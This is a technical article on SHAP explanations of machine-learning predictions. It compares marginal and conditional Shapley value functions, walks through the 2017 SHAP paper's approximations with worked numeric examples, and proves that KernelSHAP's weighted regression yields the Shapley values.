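# SHAP, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP: what they compute, and whether it is a marginal or a conditional expectation

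## Shapley values and the two ways to leave a feature out

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a family of methods for explaining individual predictions of a machine-learning model. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced it in 2017 and wrote a well-known software package for it. For a given input, SHAP assigns each feature a number, and the numbers add up to the difference between the model's prediction for that input and its average prediction. SHAP divides this difference among the features using the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for valuing each player's contribution to a joint enterprise.

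Here, a prediction model is a function $f$ that takes $n$ features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and returns a number. The *explicand* is the single input whose prediction someone wants explained. Write $X$ for an input drawn at random from the data, so that $E[f(X)]$ is the average prediction. The problem is to divide $f(x) - E[f(X)]$ among the features. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) describe a rejected loan applicant with a high income. Their model of default gave the applicant a score of 0.28, compared with an average of 0.14, and they attributed 0.10 of the difference to the number of accounts the applicant had recently opened.

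For a linear model, $f(x) = b + \sum_i \beta_i x_i$, the division is obvious. If $\mu_i$ is the mean of feature $i$, the gap between the prediction and the mean prediction is $\sum_i \beta_i (x_i - \mu_i)$, and each feature can be credited with its own term. Most models in use have no such obvious division. Suppose a model returns 1 when two conditions both hold and 0 otherwise. Meeting only one condition leaves the output at 0, so the credit each condition deserves depends on the order in which they are added.

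### The Shapley value

Game theorists had met the same difficulty. In the notation of *Advances in Value Theory* (Hart, 1990), a cooperative game consists of a finite set $N$ of players and a function $v$ that gives a worth $v(S)$ to every coalition $S \subseteq N$, with $v(\emptyset) = 0$. For example, the players could be a company's employees, and $v(S)$ the profit on a day when only the employees in $S$ work. The task is to split $v(N)$, the profit when everyone works, among the employees. Paying each employee the amount by which profit would fall if only they were absent does not work in general, because those amounts need not add up to $v(N)$.

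Shapley's answer is to average over orders of arrival. In the form that Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, found handiest for calculation, the players arrive one at a time in a random order, with all $n!$ orders equally likely, and each player collects the amount by which the worth of the coalition rises at that moment. The Shapley value is the player's average takings:

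$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{R} \left[ v(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^R) \right],$$

where $R$ runs over the orders and $P_i^R$ is the set of players who come before $i$ in order $R$. Many orders put the same players before $i$. Grouping them gives the other common version, a sum over coalitions:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} q_{|S|}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr), \qquad q_s = \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}.$$

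The sum runs over the coalitions that don't include $i$. The weight $q_{|S|}$ is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$, because those members can arrive in $|S|!$ ways and the remaining $n-|S|-1$ players can follow in any order.

In one of Shapley's own examples, a pair of gloves sells for a dollar and odd gloves are worthless. One player owns a right glove, and two others own a left glove each. The right-glove owner completes a pair in four of the six orders of arrival, all except the two in which they come first, so their value is 4/6. Each left-glove owner completes a pair only when they arrive second, just after the right-glove owner. That happens in one order, so each gets 1/6, and the three values add up to the dollar.

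Four axioms single out this rule among all possible ones, and Hart lists them as standard:

- **Efficiency.** The values add up to $v(N)$.
- **Symmetry.** Two players who contribute identically to every coalition get the same value.
- **Additivity.** The value of the sum of two games is the sum of their values.
- **Null player.** A player who never adds anything to any coalition gets zero.

Only the Shapley value satisfies these axioms. To see why, consider a game in which a coalition earns an amount $c$ if it contains every member of some group $T$, and nothing otherwise. Players outside $T$ are null and get zero. The members of $T$ are interchangeable, so they get $c/|T|$ each. Every game is a unique sum of games of this kind, so additivity fixes the values for every game. Shapley originally listed only three axioms, according to Sobolev's encyclopedia article *Shapley value*, because his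 efficiency axiom already gave null players nothing. Peyton Young later showed, as Hart reports, that additivity and the null-player axiom can be replaced by the single requirement that a player's value depend only on that player's own contributions.

### Running a model with features missing

To apply Shapley values to a prediction, we treat the features as players. A coalition $S$ is then a set of features that count as known, while the rest count as absent. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, point out that a machine-learning model must first be turned into a cooperative game. A trained model expects all its inputs, and most credit models that use income and debt, for example, cannot return a prediction from income alone. We therefore have to choose a *value function*, a rule that defines the model's prediction $v(S)$ when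 only the features in $S$ are known. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, describes this as often the most consequential modelling choice in the whole procedure.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found 26 explanation methods that work by removing features, with about a dozen different ways of removing them. The simplest is to set absent features to zero or some other fixed baseline, but zero may have no particular meaning. Chen and colleagues give the example of explaining one man's prediction from a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, with a baseline of zeros. Gender gets a credit of 0 if the data code men as 0, but −10 if the data code men as 1 and the model's coefficients change to match, even though the two models make identical predictions for everyone. Retraining the model for every subset of features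 avoids baselines, but the result hardly explains the original model.

The two value functions that dominate the literature on SHAP both average over many possible values of the absent features. They differ in where those values come from. Write $x_S$ for the explicand's values on $S$, and $X_{\bar S}$ for random values of the features outside $S$. The **marginal expectation** is

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = E\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right] = \int f(x_S, z)\, p(z)\, dz,$$

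where $p(z)$ is the joint distribution of the absent features, taken without any regard to $x_S$. The **conditional expectation** is

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right] = \int f(x_S, z)\, p(z \mid x_S)\, dz,$$

which averages over the values that the absent features tend to have in cases that match the explicand on $S$. Suppose a health model uses weight and body mass index, and only weight is known. The conditional expectation considers values of body mass index that are plausible for someone of that weight. The marginal expectation considers everybody's.

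With no features known, both choices give $E[f(X)]$, and with all of them known, both give $f(x)$. The textbook definition of a game requires the empty coalition to be worth zero, and subtracting $E[f(X)]$ from every $v(S)$ achieves this without changing any contribution. By efficiency, the features' credits then add up to $f(x) - E[f(X)]$ under either choice.

If the features are independent, knowing $x_S$ gives no information about the rest, so $p(z \mid x_S)$ equals $p(z)$ and the two expectations are the same. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, illustrate this with the model $f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, normally distributed features with mean 0 and variance 1, and the explicand $(1, 1, 1)$. With independent features, both approaches give credits of 1, 2 and 3. If the second and third features instead have correlation $\rho$, the marginal credits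 don't change. Under the conditional expectation, learning that $x_2 = 1$ also raises the expected value of $x_3$ from 0 to $\rho$, and the formula gives $2 + \rho/2$ for the second feature and $3 - \rho/2$ for the third. Both credits approach 2.5 as the correlation approaches 1.

In practice nobody knows $p$, and the averages have to come from data. For the marginal expectation this is simple. Take a *background dataset*, a collection of rows $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(m)}$ that is usually all or part of the training data. In each row, overwrite the features in $S$ with the explicand's values, run the model on the resulting hybrid, and average the outputs:

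$$v(S) \approx \frac{1}{m} \sum_{b=1}^{m} f\left(x_S, x^{(b)}_{\bar S}\right).$$

The SHAP documentation suggests using the whole training set as the background dataset for small problems, and a single reference row or a clustered summary of the data for larger ones. The formula averages over the background rows, so the resulting Shapley values are also averages over those rows. Merrick and Taly therefore interpret them as contrasts. Each row defines a game that explains why the explicand's prediction differs from that row's, and a feature's final credit is its mean credit across these games. Changing the background dataset therefore changes what the model's prediction is compared with.

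No such shortcut exists for the conditional expectation. Estimating it directly would require averaging over the rows that match the explicand on $S$, and there may be no matching row except the explicand itself. Chen and colleagues give the example of a height of 5.879 feet.

### An example with two bits

A small example from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference between the two expectations. Two binary features are always equal in the data, with $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ each having probability 1/2. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so $x_2$ is a *dummy feature*, one whose value never changes the output. For the explicand $(1,1)$, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 1/2, so the two features' Shapley values must sum to 1/2.

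| Known features | Conditional expectation | Marginal expectation |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1 | 1/2 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only in the row where just $x_2 = 1$ is known. The conditional expectation of the output is 1 there, because $x_1$ must then also be 1. The marginal expectation still sets $x_1$ to 0 half the time and 1 the other half, so the output averages 1/2.

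With two features there are only two orders. Under the conditional expectation, whichever feature comes first raises the worth from 1/2 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each feature gets an average credit of 1/4. Under the marginal expectation, $x_1$ adds 1/2 in either order and $x_2$ adds nothing, so the credits are 1/2 and 0. For the explicand $(0,0)$ the signs flip, and the conditional credit of $x_2$, which the model doesn't use, becomes −1/4.

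The conditional game gives half the credit to $x_2$, a feature the model never reads, without violating the null-player axiom. The axiom concerns players in the game $v$, and $x_2$ is not a null player in the conditional game because learning it changes the expected prediction. Janzing and colleagues draw this distinction between a property of the game and a property of the model, and argue that the property of the model is the one that matters. Computing the worth of $x_2$ alone with the marginal expectation, however, requires running the model on $(0,1)$, an input that never occurs. Inputs that have little or no probability under the data distribution are called *off-manifold*, and the conditional expectation avoids them by construction. Much of the dispute over SHAP is about whether it is worse to credit a feature the model doesn't read or to run the model on off-manifold inputs.

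### Drawing absent features together or one at a time

The marginal expectation ignores the dependence between the known features and the absent ones, but keeps the dependence among the absent features. If income and debt are both absent, for example, their values come from the same person in the background dataset. An earlier method, Quantitative Input Influence, goes further and draws each absent feature separately from its own distribution. People sometimes confuse the two approaches.

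Merrick and Taly give an example where all three rules produce different answers. A removal firm's model recommends only applicants who are male and good lifters. In the data, 50% of applicants are men who are good lifters, 40% are men who are not, and 10% are women who are not. No women in the data are good lifters. The explicand is a man who is a good lifter, and the model's output for him is 1.

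| Absent features | v(none) | v(male) | v(lifter) | v(both) | Credit to male | Credit to lifter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.50 | 0.556 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| Marginal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| Drawn separately | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.075 | 0.475 |

The last two rows differ only in the first entry. That entry is for the empty coalition, the only one with both features absent, and so the only one where the dependence between absent features can matter. Drawing sex and lifting separately gives $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ instead of the true average of 0.5, so the credits no longer add up to the gap between this prediction and the true average.

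The model treats its two inputs alike and the explicand has the same value on both, yet the inputs get unequal credit in every row. Merrick and Taly find this counterintuitive. Janzing and colleagues, discussing a similar case, think it reasonable because a value further from its average moves the prediction further from the average prediction. Among these applicants, being a good lifter is less common than being male, so the explicand's lifting value is further from its average.

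### Names for the same two things

The terminology is inconsistent. Chen, Janizek and colleagues call the conditional expectation "observational" and the marginal one "interventional", and both labels are still in use, for instance in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) write CES for Shapley values built on conditional expectations and RBShap, for "random baseline", for the version that draws whole baseline rows from the data. "Interventional" is especially easy to misread, because the intervention changes the numbers that enter the program and implies nothing about what would happen if someone changed a person's actual income or weight. Chen and colleagues prefer "marginal" for this reason in their 2022 survey. *Marginal Shapley values* are the Shapley values of the game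 whose value function is the marginal expectation, and *conditional Shapley values* are those of the game that uses the conditional expectation.

"Marginal" also has more than one meaning. Game theorists call $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$ a player's marginal contribution, whichever value function is in use. Merrick and Taly use "joint-marginal" for a distribution in which features are drawn separately, whereas *Explaining by Removing* uses "joint marginal distribution" for the one in which absent features are drawn together.

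Recent papers also disagree on which version is the normal one. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that the marginal version now dominates. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), from the same month, describes the conditional version as standard and cites Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper for it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the marginal version the most common and cites the same 2017 paper.

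## What the 2017 SHAP paper defines and what it approximates

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines SHAP values as the Shapley values of a conditional expectation. To compute them, it then assumes that the features are independent, which turns the conditional expectation into a marginal one. The paper therefore gives some support to both the conditional and the marginal description of SHAP, and the theorem people usually cite it for is compatible with either.

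### Explanations as additive models

Lundberg and Lee begin with a class of explanations wider than Shapley values. They treat an explanation as a second, simpler model $g$ that approximates $f$ around the explicand. The inputs of $g$ are $M$ bits, $z' = (z'_1, \dots, z'_M)$, where 1 means that a feature is present and 0 that it is absent. An explanation is additive if

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i,$$

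so that the presence of feature $i$ adds $\phi_i$ to the output, whatever else is present.

Comparing $g$ with $f$ requires a mapping $h_x$ that turns a string of bits back into an input for $f$. Methods do this differently. LIME, a 2016 method that fits a simple model around a single prediction, sets an absent word's count to zero in text and replaces an absent image patch with an average of neighbouring pixels. DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks, gives an absent input a reference value that the user picks. Both produce additive explanations, as do four other methods that Lundberg and Lee examine, three of which already used the Shapley value.

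The explicand $x$ has its own string of bits, $x'$, with $h_x(x') = x$. If $x$ is a row of a table, every bit of $x'$ is normally 1. If $x$ is a text, the bits for words it does not contain are 0.

### The uniqueness theorem

Lundberg and Lee ask for three properties:

- **Local accuracy.** The explanation matches the model at the explicand, so $\phi_0$ and the credits of the features present add up to $f(x)$.
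- **Missingness.** A feature with $x'_i = 0$ gets no credit.
- **Consistency.** If a model changes so that feature $i$ contributes at least as much as before to every coalition, the credit for $i$ does not fall.

Local accuracy restates the efficiency axiom. Consistency is close to Young's condition that a player's value depends only on that player's own contributions. If feature $i$ contributes identically in two models, consistency applies in both directions, so the two credits must be equal. Missingness has no effect when every feature of the input being explained is present, as in most tabular data.

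Lundberg and Lee state in Theorem 1 that only one additive explanation has all three properties. Its credits are the Shapley values of the game $v(S) = f(h_x(z'))$, where $S$ is the set of features whose bit in $z'$ is 1. They rely on Young's 1985 result and do not write out a full proof. Van Batenburg (2025) gives one in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, but had to correct both the weights in Lundberg and Lee's printed formula and their list of properties.

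The missing property is symmetry. Lundberg and Lee had included it among their assumptions in a short 2016 precursor, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*. In 2017 they dropped it, arguing that consistency already implies it, but it does not. Suppose two features have $v(\emptyset) = 0$, $v(\{1\}) = v(\{2\}) = 1$ and $v(\{1,2\}) = 3$. The features are interchangeable, and the Shapley value gives each 1.5. Van Batenburg considers a rule that always adds feature 2 first, which gives feature 2 a credit of 1 and feature 1 a credit of 2. These credits still add up to 3. The rule is also consistent, because if a feature's contribution to every subset of the other features rises, its contribution in this order rises too. Sundararajan and Najmi had earlier given a similar counterexample with three features.

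*The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, an online comment on the theorem, proves that without symmetry, any weighted average over the orders of arrival satisfies the theorem's conditions. With symmetry restored, the theorem holds and the weights must be equal. Someone might want unequal weights, though. For example, doctors almost always examine an arm for pain and swelling before they X-ray it, and the examination tells them much less if the X-ray comes first, but the Shapley value gives both orders the same weight.

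The more important limitation, which Lundberg and Lee state themselves, is that the result holds "for a given simplified input mapping". All the properties, including symmetry, concern the numbers $v(S)$ and how to divide them, not how $v(S)$ should depend on the model and the data. In the earlier example of two bits that are always equal, the conditional credits and the marginal credits are each the unique solution for their own game. The theorem therefore can't be used to argue against either expectation, though it can be used to argue against LIME's choice of regression weights, which does not generally recover the Shapley values of LIME's own game. Sundararajan and Najmi also criticize the axiomatic justification for SHAP for not covering the choice of conditional expectations.

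The user studies in the 2017 paper don't settle the choice between marginal and conditional expectations either. In one study, participants read about three men who were paid according to the best score among them. The men got 5, 4 and 0 questions right, so together they earned \$5. The Shapley values are \$3, \$2 and \$0. In this study and another about a sickness score, Lundberg and Lee found that people's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. But the story already tells participants how much the group would earn without any one of the men. The study is therefore evidence of how people divide the earnings of a known game. It included no correlated data, for which the two expectations could define different games.

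### Equations 9 to 12

The choice of game comes after the theorem, in four numbered lines. In the notation used here, they are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f(h_x(z')) &= E\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right] && (9)\\
&= E_{X_{\bar S} \mid X_S = x_S}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right] && (10)\\
&\approx E_{X_{\bar S}}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right] && (11)\\
&\approx f\left(x_S, E[X_{\bar S}]\right) && (12)
\end{aligned}
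$$

Equation 9 is the definition. Strictly, $h_x(z')$ is an input with missing values for the absent features, and Lundberg and Lee substitute the conditional expectation for the model's output on that input.

Equation 10 changes nothing. It spells out that the average runs over the absent features, with their distribution given the known ones.

Equation 11 drops the condition, which leaves the marginal expectation. Lundberg and Lee label this step "assume feature independence". If the features are dependent, equation 11 generally defines a different game from equation 10, and drawing more samples won't bring the Shapley values of the two games closer.

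Equation 12 averages the values of the absent features and runs $f$ once, instead of running $f$ on many values and averaging the outputs. The two results are the same for a linear model but usually differ for other models. Equation 12 also depends on the previous step, because with a linear model but dependent features, equation 10 reduces to a single run at the *conditional* means of the absent features, while equation 12 uses their ordinary means.

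A product of two correlated features shows what each step does. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, and let both features be normally distributed with mean 1, variance 1 and correlation 0.5. The explicand is $(3, 2)$, so the prediction is 6. With this correlation, if one feature is some distance above its mean, the expected value of the other rises by half that distance. For example, given $x_1 = 3$, the expected value of $x_2$ rises from 1 to 2.

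| Equation | v(none) | v(x₁) | v(x₂) | v(both) | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 10, conditional | 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3.75 | 0.75 |
| 11, marginal | 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2.75 | 1.75 |
| 12, run at the mean | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 2 |

Under the conditional expectation, knowing $x_1$ alone brings the expected output to 6, so $x_2$ contributes nothing when it is added second. Assuming independence removes that effect and moves one unit of credit from $x_1$ to $x_2$. The attributions still sum to 4.5, the prediction minus the average prediction.

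The last step also changes the total. The model's output at the mean input is $1 \times 1 = 1$, but its average output is 1.5 because the features tend to be high together. The credits in the bottom row therefore add up to 5, which is the explicand's prediction minus the output at the mean input, rather than minus the average output.

If the two features were independent, the credits would be 3 and 2 in all three rows, even though the model isn't linear, because the mean of a product of independent variables is the product of their means. So linearity is sufficient for the last step but not always necessary.

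### Which method uses which equation

No method in the 2017 paper estimates equation 10 for dependent features. *Shapley sampling*, an older method that averages a feature's contribution over randomly chosen orders, uses equation 11. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduce, computes all the credits at once with a weighted regression on coalitions. The regression accepts any value function, and the paper proposes using equation 11 or equation 12. A background dataset made of a sample of real rows gives an estimate of equation 11, and one with a single row of feature means gives equation 12.

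*Linear SHAP* needs no sampling. For $f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$ and independent features, the credits are

$$\phi_i = w_i\left(x_i - E[X_i]\right).$$

These are the same credits that seemed obvious for a linear model before we introduced game theory. Because the model is linear, equations 11 and 12 agree, and the formula gives the exact marginal Shapley values even if the features are dependent. With dependent features, however, these values may differ from the conditional ones. The paper gives the starting value $\phi_0$ as $b$, which is correct only if the terms $w_j E[X_j]$ sum to zero. Otherwise, local accuracy requires $\phi_0$ to be the average prediction, $b + \sum_j w_j E[X_j]$.

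*Deep SHAP* makes every approximation up to equation 12. It adapts DeepLIFT, a method that passes credit from a neural network's output back to its inputs, and uses each input's mean as the reference value. A network consists of simple components, such as weighted sums and functions of one variable, whose Shapley values are easy to work out. Deep SHAP divides each of these values by the difference between the component's input and that input's mean to get a multiplier, which acts like a slope. It then combines the multipliers by the chain rule and multiplies the result for each original input by that input's difference from its mean.

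Deep SHAP is fast, but its credits can depend on how someone wrote the network. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a product of three features, with an explicand of ones and a baseline of zeros. If the network computes $x_1 x_2$ and then multiplies by $x_3$, Deep SHAP gives credits of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it computes $x_2 x_3$ first, the credits are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Both networks compute the same function, and its Shapley value is 1/3 for each feature.

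*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) later revised the method's reference input, stating that a single average baseline is the wrong choice for a non-linear model. The revised version explains the prediction against each of many baselines and averages the results. This changes the target from equation 12 to equation 11, but the backward pass is still an approximation.

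They illustrate the problem with an image classifier. When the baseline was an all-black image, dark pixels got very little credit even where they seemed to matter, because replacing a black pixel with black changes nothing. With 1,000 random training images as baselines, the dark pixels got a large share of the credit.

### Where the marginal version came from

The combination of a conditional definition and a marginal computation is older than SHAP. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko arrived at it over several papers. In 2009, they and a co-author removed features by retraining the model without them. In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010), the two instead kept the original model and averaged its output over all possible values of the absent features, giving every combination equal weight.

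Štrumbelj and Kononenko use the example "1 OR 1". Earlier methods changed one feature at a time, which left the output at 1, so they assigned no importance to either feature. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method also includes the case in which both values are unknown, where the average output is 3/4. Knowing either value raises the average to 1, and each feature gets a credit of 1/8.

Four years later, in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (2014), Štrumbelj and Kononenko put the data distribution into the definition. They define the prediction for a subset of known features as the expected output given those features' values. This is equation 9 of the SHAP paper in different symbols. They then restrict themselves to independent features because the terms would otherwise take too long to compute.

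To estimate the credit of feature $i$, their algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. Pick a random order of the features and a random instance $w$.
2. Build one hybrid input that takes the explicand's values for feature $i$ and everything before it in the order, and the values of $w$ for the rest.
3. Build a second hybrid that is identical except that feature $i$ also comes from $w$.
4. Record the difference between the model's outputs on the two hybrids.

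The average of these differences is an unbiased estimate of the Shapley value under the assumed distribution. If the instances $w$ are rows from the training data, as Lundberg and Lee describe, the average estimates the marginal Shapley value. None of the four steps selects rows for their similarity to the explicand, so the algorithm cannot recover the conditional expectation in the definition unless the features are independent.

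Datta, Sen and Zick independently reached a similar procedure in their 2016 paper, *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*. Assigning credit to features was only part of their framework for measuring how much inputs influence automated decisions, such as lending decisions. Lundberg and Lee describe the paper's sampling method as nearly identical to Shapley sampling. The main difference, as in the removal-firm example, is that Quantitative Input Influence draws each absent feature separately. This makes no difference under the independence assumption that Lundberg and Lee attach to equation 11, and they treat the two methods as equivalent.

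### Three kinds of Shapley value

Sundararajan and Najmi sort the methods by what a user has to supply besides the model and the input being explained. CES, their name for conditional Shapley values, needs a distribution over the features. The 2017 SHAP paper uses this definition in equations 9 and 10.

Baseline Shapley, or BShap, needs only one other input, the baseline $b$, and uses the value function

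$$v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S}).$$

Equation 12 is BShap with the feature means as the baseline. RBShap, the random-baseline version, averages the BShap credits over baselines drawn from a distribution. Sundararajan and Najmi find that equation 11 implicitly uses RBShap.

CES and RBShap give the same credits when the features are independent. If the model is also linear, BShap with the feature means as its baseline gives those credits too. Lundberg and Lee assume independence and linearity for their two approximations. Without these assumptions, the three methods can give different credits for the same model and explicand, as in the product example, and all three sets are Shapley values.

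Sundararajan and Najmi show that CES can give almost the same credits as BShap under a suitable made-up distribution. In this distribution, each feature independently takes the explicand's value with some tiny probability, and the baseline's value otherwise. Given that the features in $S$ have the explicand's values, the others almost certainly have the baseline's, so the conditional expectation is almost exactly $f(x_S, b_{\bar S})$. The definition in equation 9 can therefore still produce baseline credits if the distribution doesn't have to be based on the data.

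To single out one method, we need axioms about the model $f$ as well as the game $v$. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that BShap is the only method that satisfies one such set of axioms. One of these axioms requires the credits to stay the same when a feature's units change, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The theorem still takes the baseline as given.

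## KernelSHAP as a weighted regression

KernelSHAP estimates the Shapley values of all features at once by fitting a linear model to the worths $v(S)$. Lundberg and Lee took this kind of regression from LIME, which uses it to explain predictions, and changed the weights so that the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values.

### The regression in LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to explain any classifier without access to its internals. LIME represents the explicand as a string of ones, one for each word or image patch, and switches off random subsets of them. It runs the model on each altered input and records the output. This produces a small dataset in which each row is a string of bits and the target is the model's output. LIME then fits a linear model to these rows, weighting each by

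$$\exp\left(-D^2/\sigma^2\right),$$

where $D$ is the distance between the altered input and the explicand, and $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The coefficients are the explanation. To keep the explanation short, LIME first selects a few features with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then fits only those.

In one example, a classifier distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that one of the classifier's predictions relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

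The coefficients depend on the distance and the width $\sigma$, which the user has to choose. Take the model $f(x) = x_1x_2 + x_3$ with explicand $(1,1,1)$ and baseline $(0,0,0)$, so that switching a feature off sets it to 0. Suppose the dataset contains each of the eight coalitions once, and each switched-off feature halves a row's weight. LIME's formula gives these weights if $D^2$ counts the switched-off features and $\sigma$ has the right value. The fitted coefficients are then 2/3, 2/3 and 1, with an intercept of −4/9. As the kernel narrows, all three coefficients approach 1, because switching off any single feature of the explicand lowers the output by 1. The output is 2 higher at the explicand than at the baseline, but the coefficients add up to 7/3 with the first kernel and nearly 3 with a very narrow one.

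Changing the kernel can reverse the sign of an effect. Lundberg and Lee found such a reversal in their 2016 precursor to the SHAP paper, when they compared LIME's kernel with their own on a decision tree with ten features.

### The Shapley kernel

KernelSHAP fits the same kind of linear model but gives a coalition of size $s$ among $M$ features the weight

$$\pi(s) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\, s\, (M-s)}.$$

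The *Shapley kernel* weights each coalition by its size. With four features, the weights are 1/4 for each coalition of one feature, 1/8 for each pair and 1/4 for each coalition of three. The relative weight of mid-sized coalitions falls quickly as features are added. With 15 features, a coalition of one has 1,716 times the weight of a coalition of seven.

Unlike LIME's kernel, the Shapley kernel is symmetric. A coalition with one known feature gets the same weight as a coalition with one absent feature, although the first usually produces an input much less like the explicand. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) describes LIME and KernelSHAP as the same squared-error fit over different neighbourhoods of the explicand. It also proves that when the model is more complex than the explanation, no explanation can approximate the model well in every neighbourhood.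 The Shapley kernel is therefore justified because it recovers the Shapley values, not because it gives a better local approximation.

For the empty coalition and the full one, the formula divides by zero, and the weight is infinite. An infinite weight means that the regression must fit that coalition exactly. The fitted value for the empty coalition is the intercept $\phi_0$, so $\phi_0 = v(\emptyset)$. For the full coalition $N$, the intercept and all the credits must add up to $v(N)$. With these two requirements written as constraints, the problem is to minimize

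$$\sum_{0<|S|<M} \pi(|S|)\left[v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{k \in S}\phi_k\right]^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{k=1}^{M} \phi_k = v(N) - v(\emptyset).$$

The second constraint is local accuracy, which LIME's coefficients failed to satisfy in the example above. There is no penalty for using many features.

Game theorists knew this result long before SHAP. Faigle and Grabisch (2016) report in *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* that Charnes and colleagues solved the constrained problem in 1988 for any positive weights that depend only on coalition size, and showed that one choice of weights gives the Shapley value. *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (2024) cites Theorem 3 of the 1988 paper for the result. Lundberg and Lee credit the earlier result in a footnote and say they came across it while preparing their own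 paper. Dragan reports in *The Least Square Values and the Shapley Value for Cooperative TU Games* that M. Keane had solved a closely related problem in 1968.

### Why the solution is the Shapley value

Lundberg and Lee motivate the regression by observing that a Shapley value is a difference of means, and that a mean is itself a least-squares estimate. A full proof takes only a few more steps. Expanding the factorials gives a simpler form of the kernel:

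$$\pi(s) = \frac{1}{M\binom{M-2}{s-1}}.$$

*Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (2025) uses this form but omits the constant factor $1/M$, which does not change the solution. Faigle and Grabisch print the binomial coefficient as the weight, but the correct weight is its reciprocal.

Suppose the credits $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_M$ minimize the weighted error, and consider moving a tiny amount of credit from feature $j$ to feature $i$. The total stays the same, so the constraint still holds. The fit changes only for coalitions that contain exactly one of the two features. Each of these is either $T \cup \{i\}$ or $T \cup \{j\}$, where $T$ contains neither. At the minimum, the error must have zero slope in this direction. The credits of the features in $T$ cancel, leaving

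$$\sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \pi(|T|+1)\left[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) - (\phi_i - \phi_j)\right] = 0.$$

So $\phi_i - \phi_j$ is a weighted average of the differences $v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\})$. There are $\binom{M-2}{t}$ coalitions $T$ of size $t$, and each has weight $1/\left(M\binom{M-2}{t}\right)$, so each size has total weight $1/M$. The possible sizes run from 0 to $M-2$, which makes the sum of all the weights $(M-1)/M$. Dividing by it gives

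$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{1}{(M-1)\binom{M-2}{|T|}}\left[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\})\right].$$

The Shapley values have the same differences. In the Shapley formula, a coalition of size $t$ has weight $p_t = t!\,(M-t-1)!/M!$. For a given $T$ of size $t$, feature $i$ can join either $T$ or $T \cup \{j\}$, and feature $j$ can join either $T$ or $T \cup \{i\}$. When we subtract one Shapley value from the other, $v(T)$ and $v(T \cup \{i,j\})$ cancel. This leaves $v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\})$ with weight

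$$p_t + p_{t+1} = \frac{t!\,(M-t-2)!}{M!}\left[(M-t-1)+(t+1)\right] = \frac{t!\,(M-t-2)!}{(M-1)!} = \frac{1}{(M-1)\binom{M-2}{t}}.$$

This is the weight in the regression, so the two sets of credits have the same difference for every pair of features. They also have the same total, $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. The total and the differences determine every credit, so the two sets are identical. The error is a convex function of the credits, so it is at its minimum where its slope is zero.

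The proof also explains the dip in the kernel. When the regression compares two features, every size of $T$ has to count equally, however many coalitions have that size. With 15 features, there is one $T$ of size 0 but 1,716 of size 6, so each $T$ of size 6 gets 1/1,716 of the weight of the empty one.

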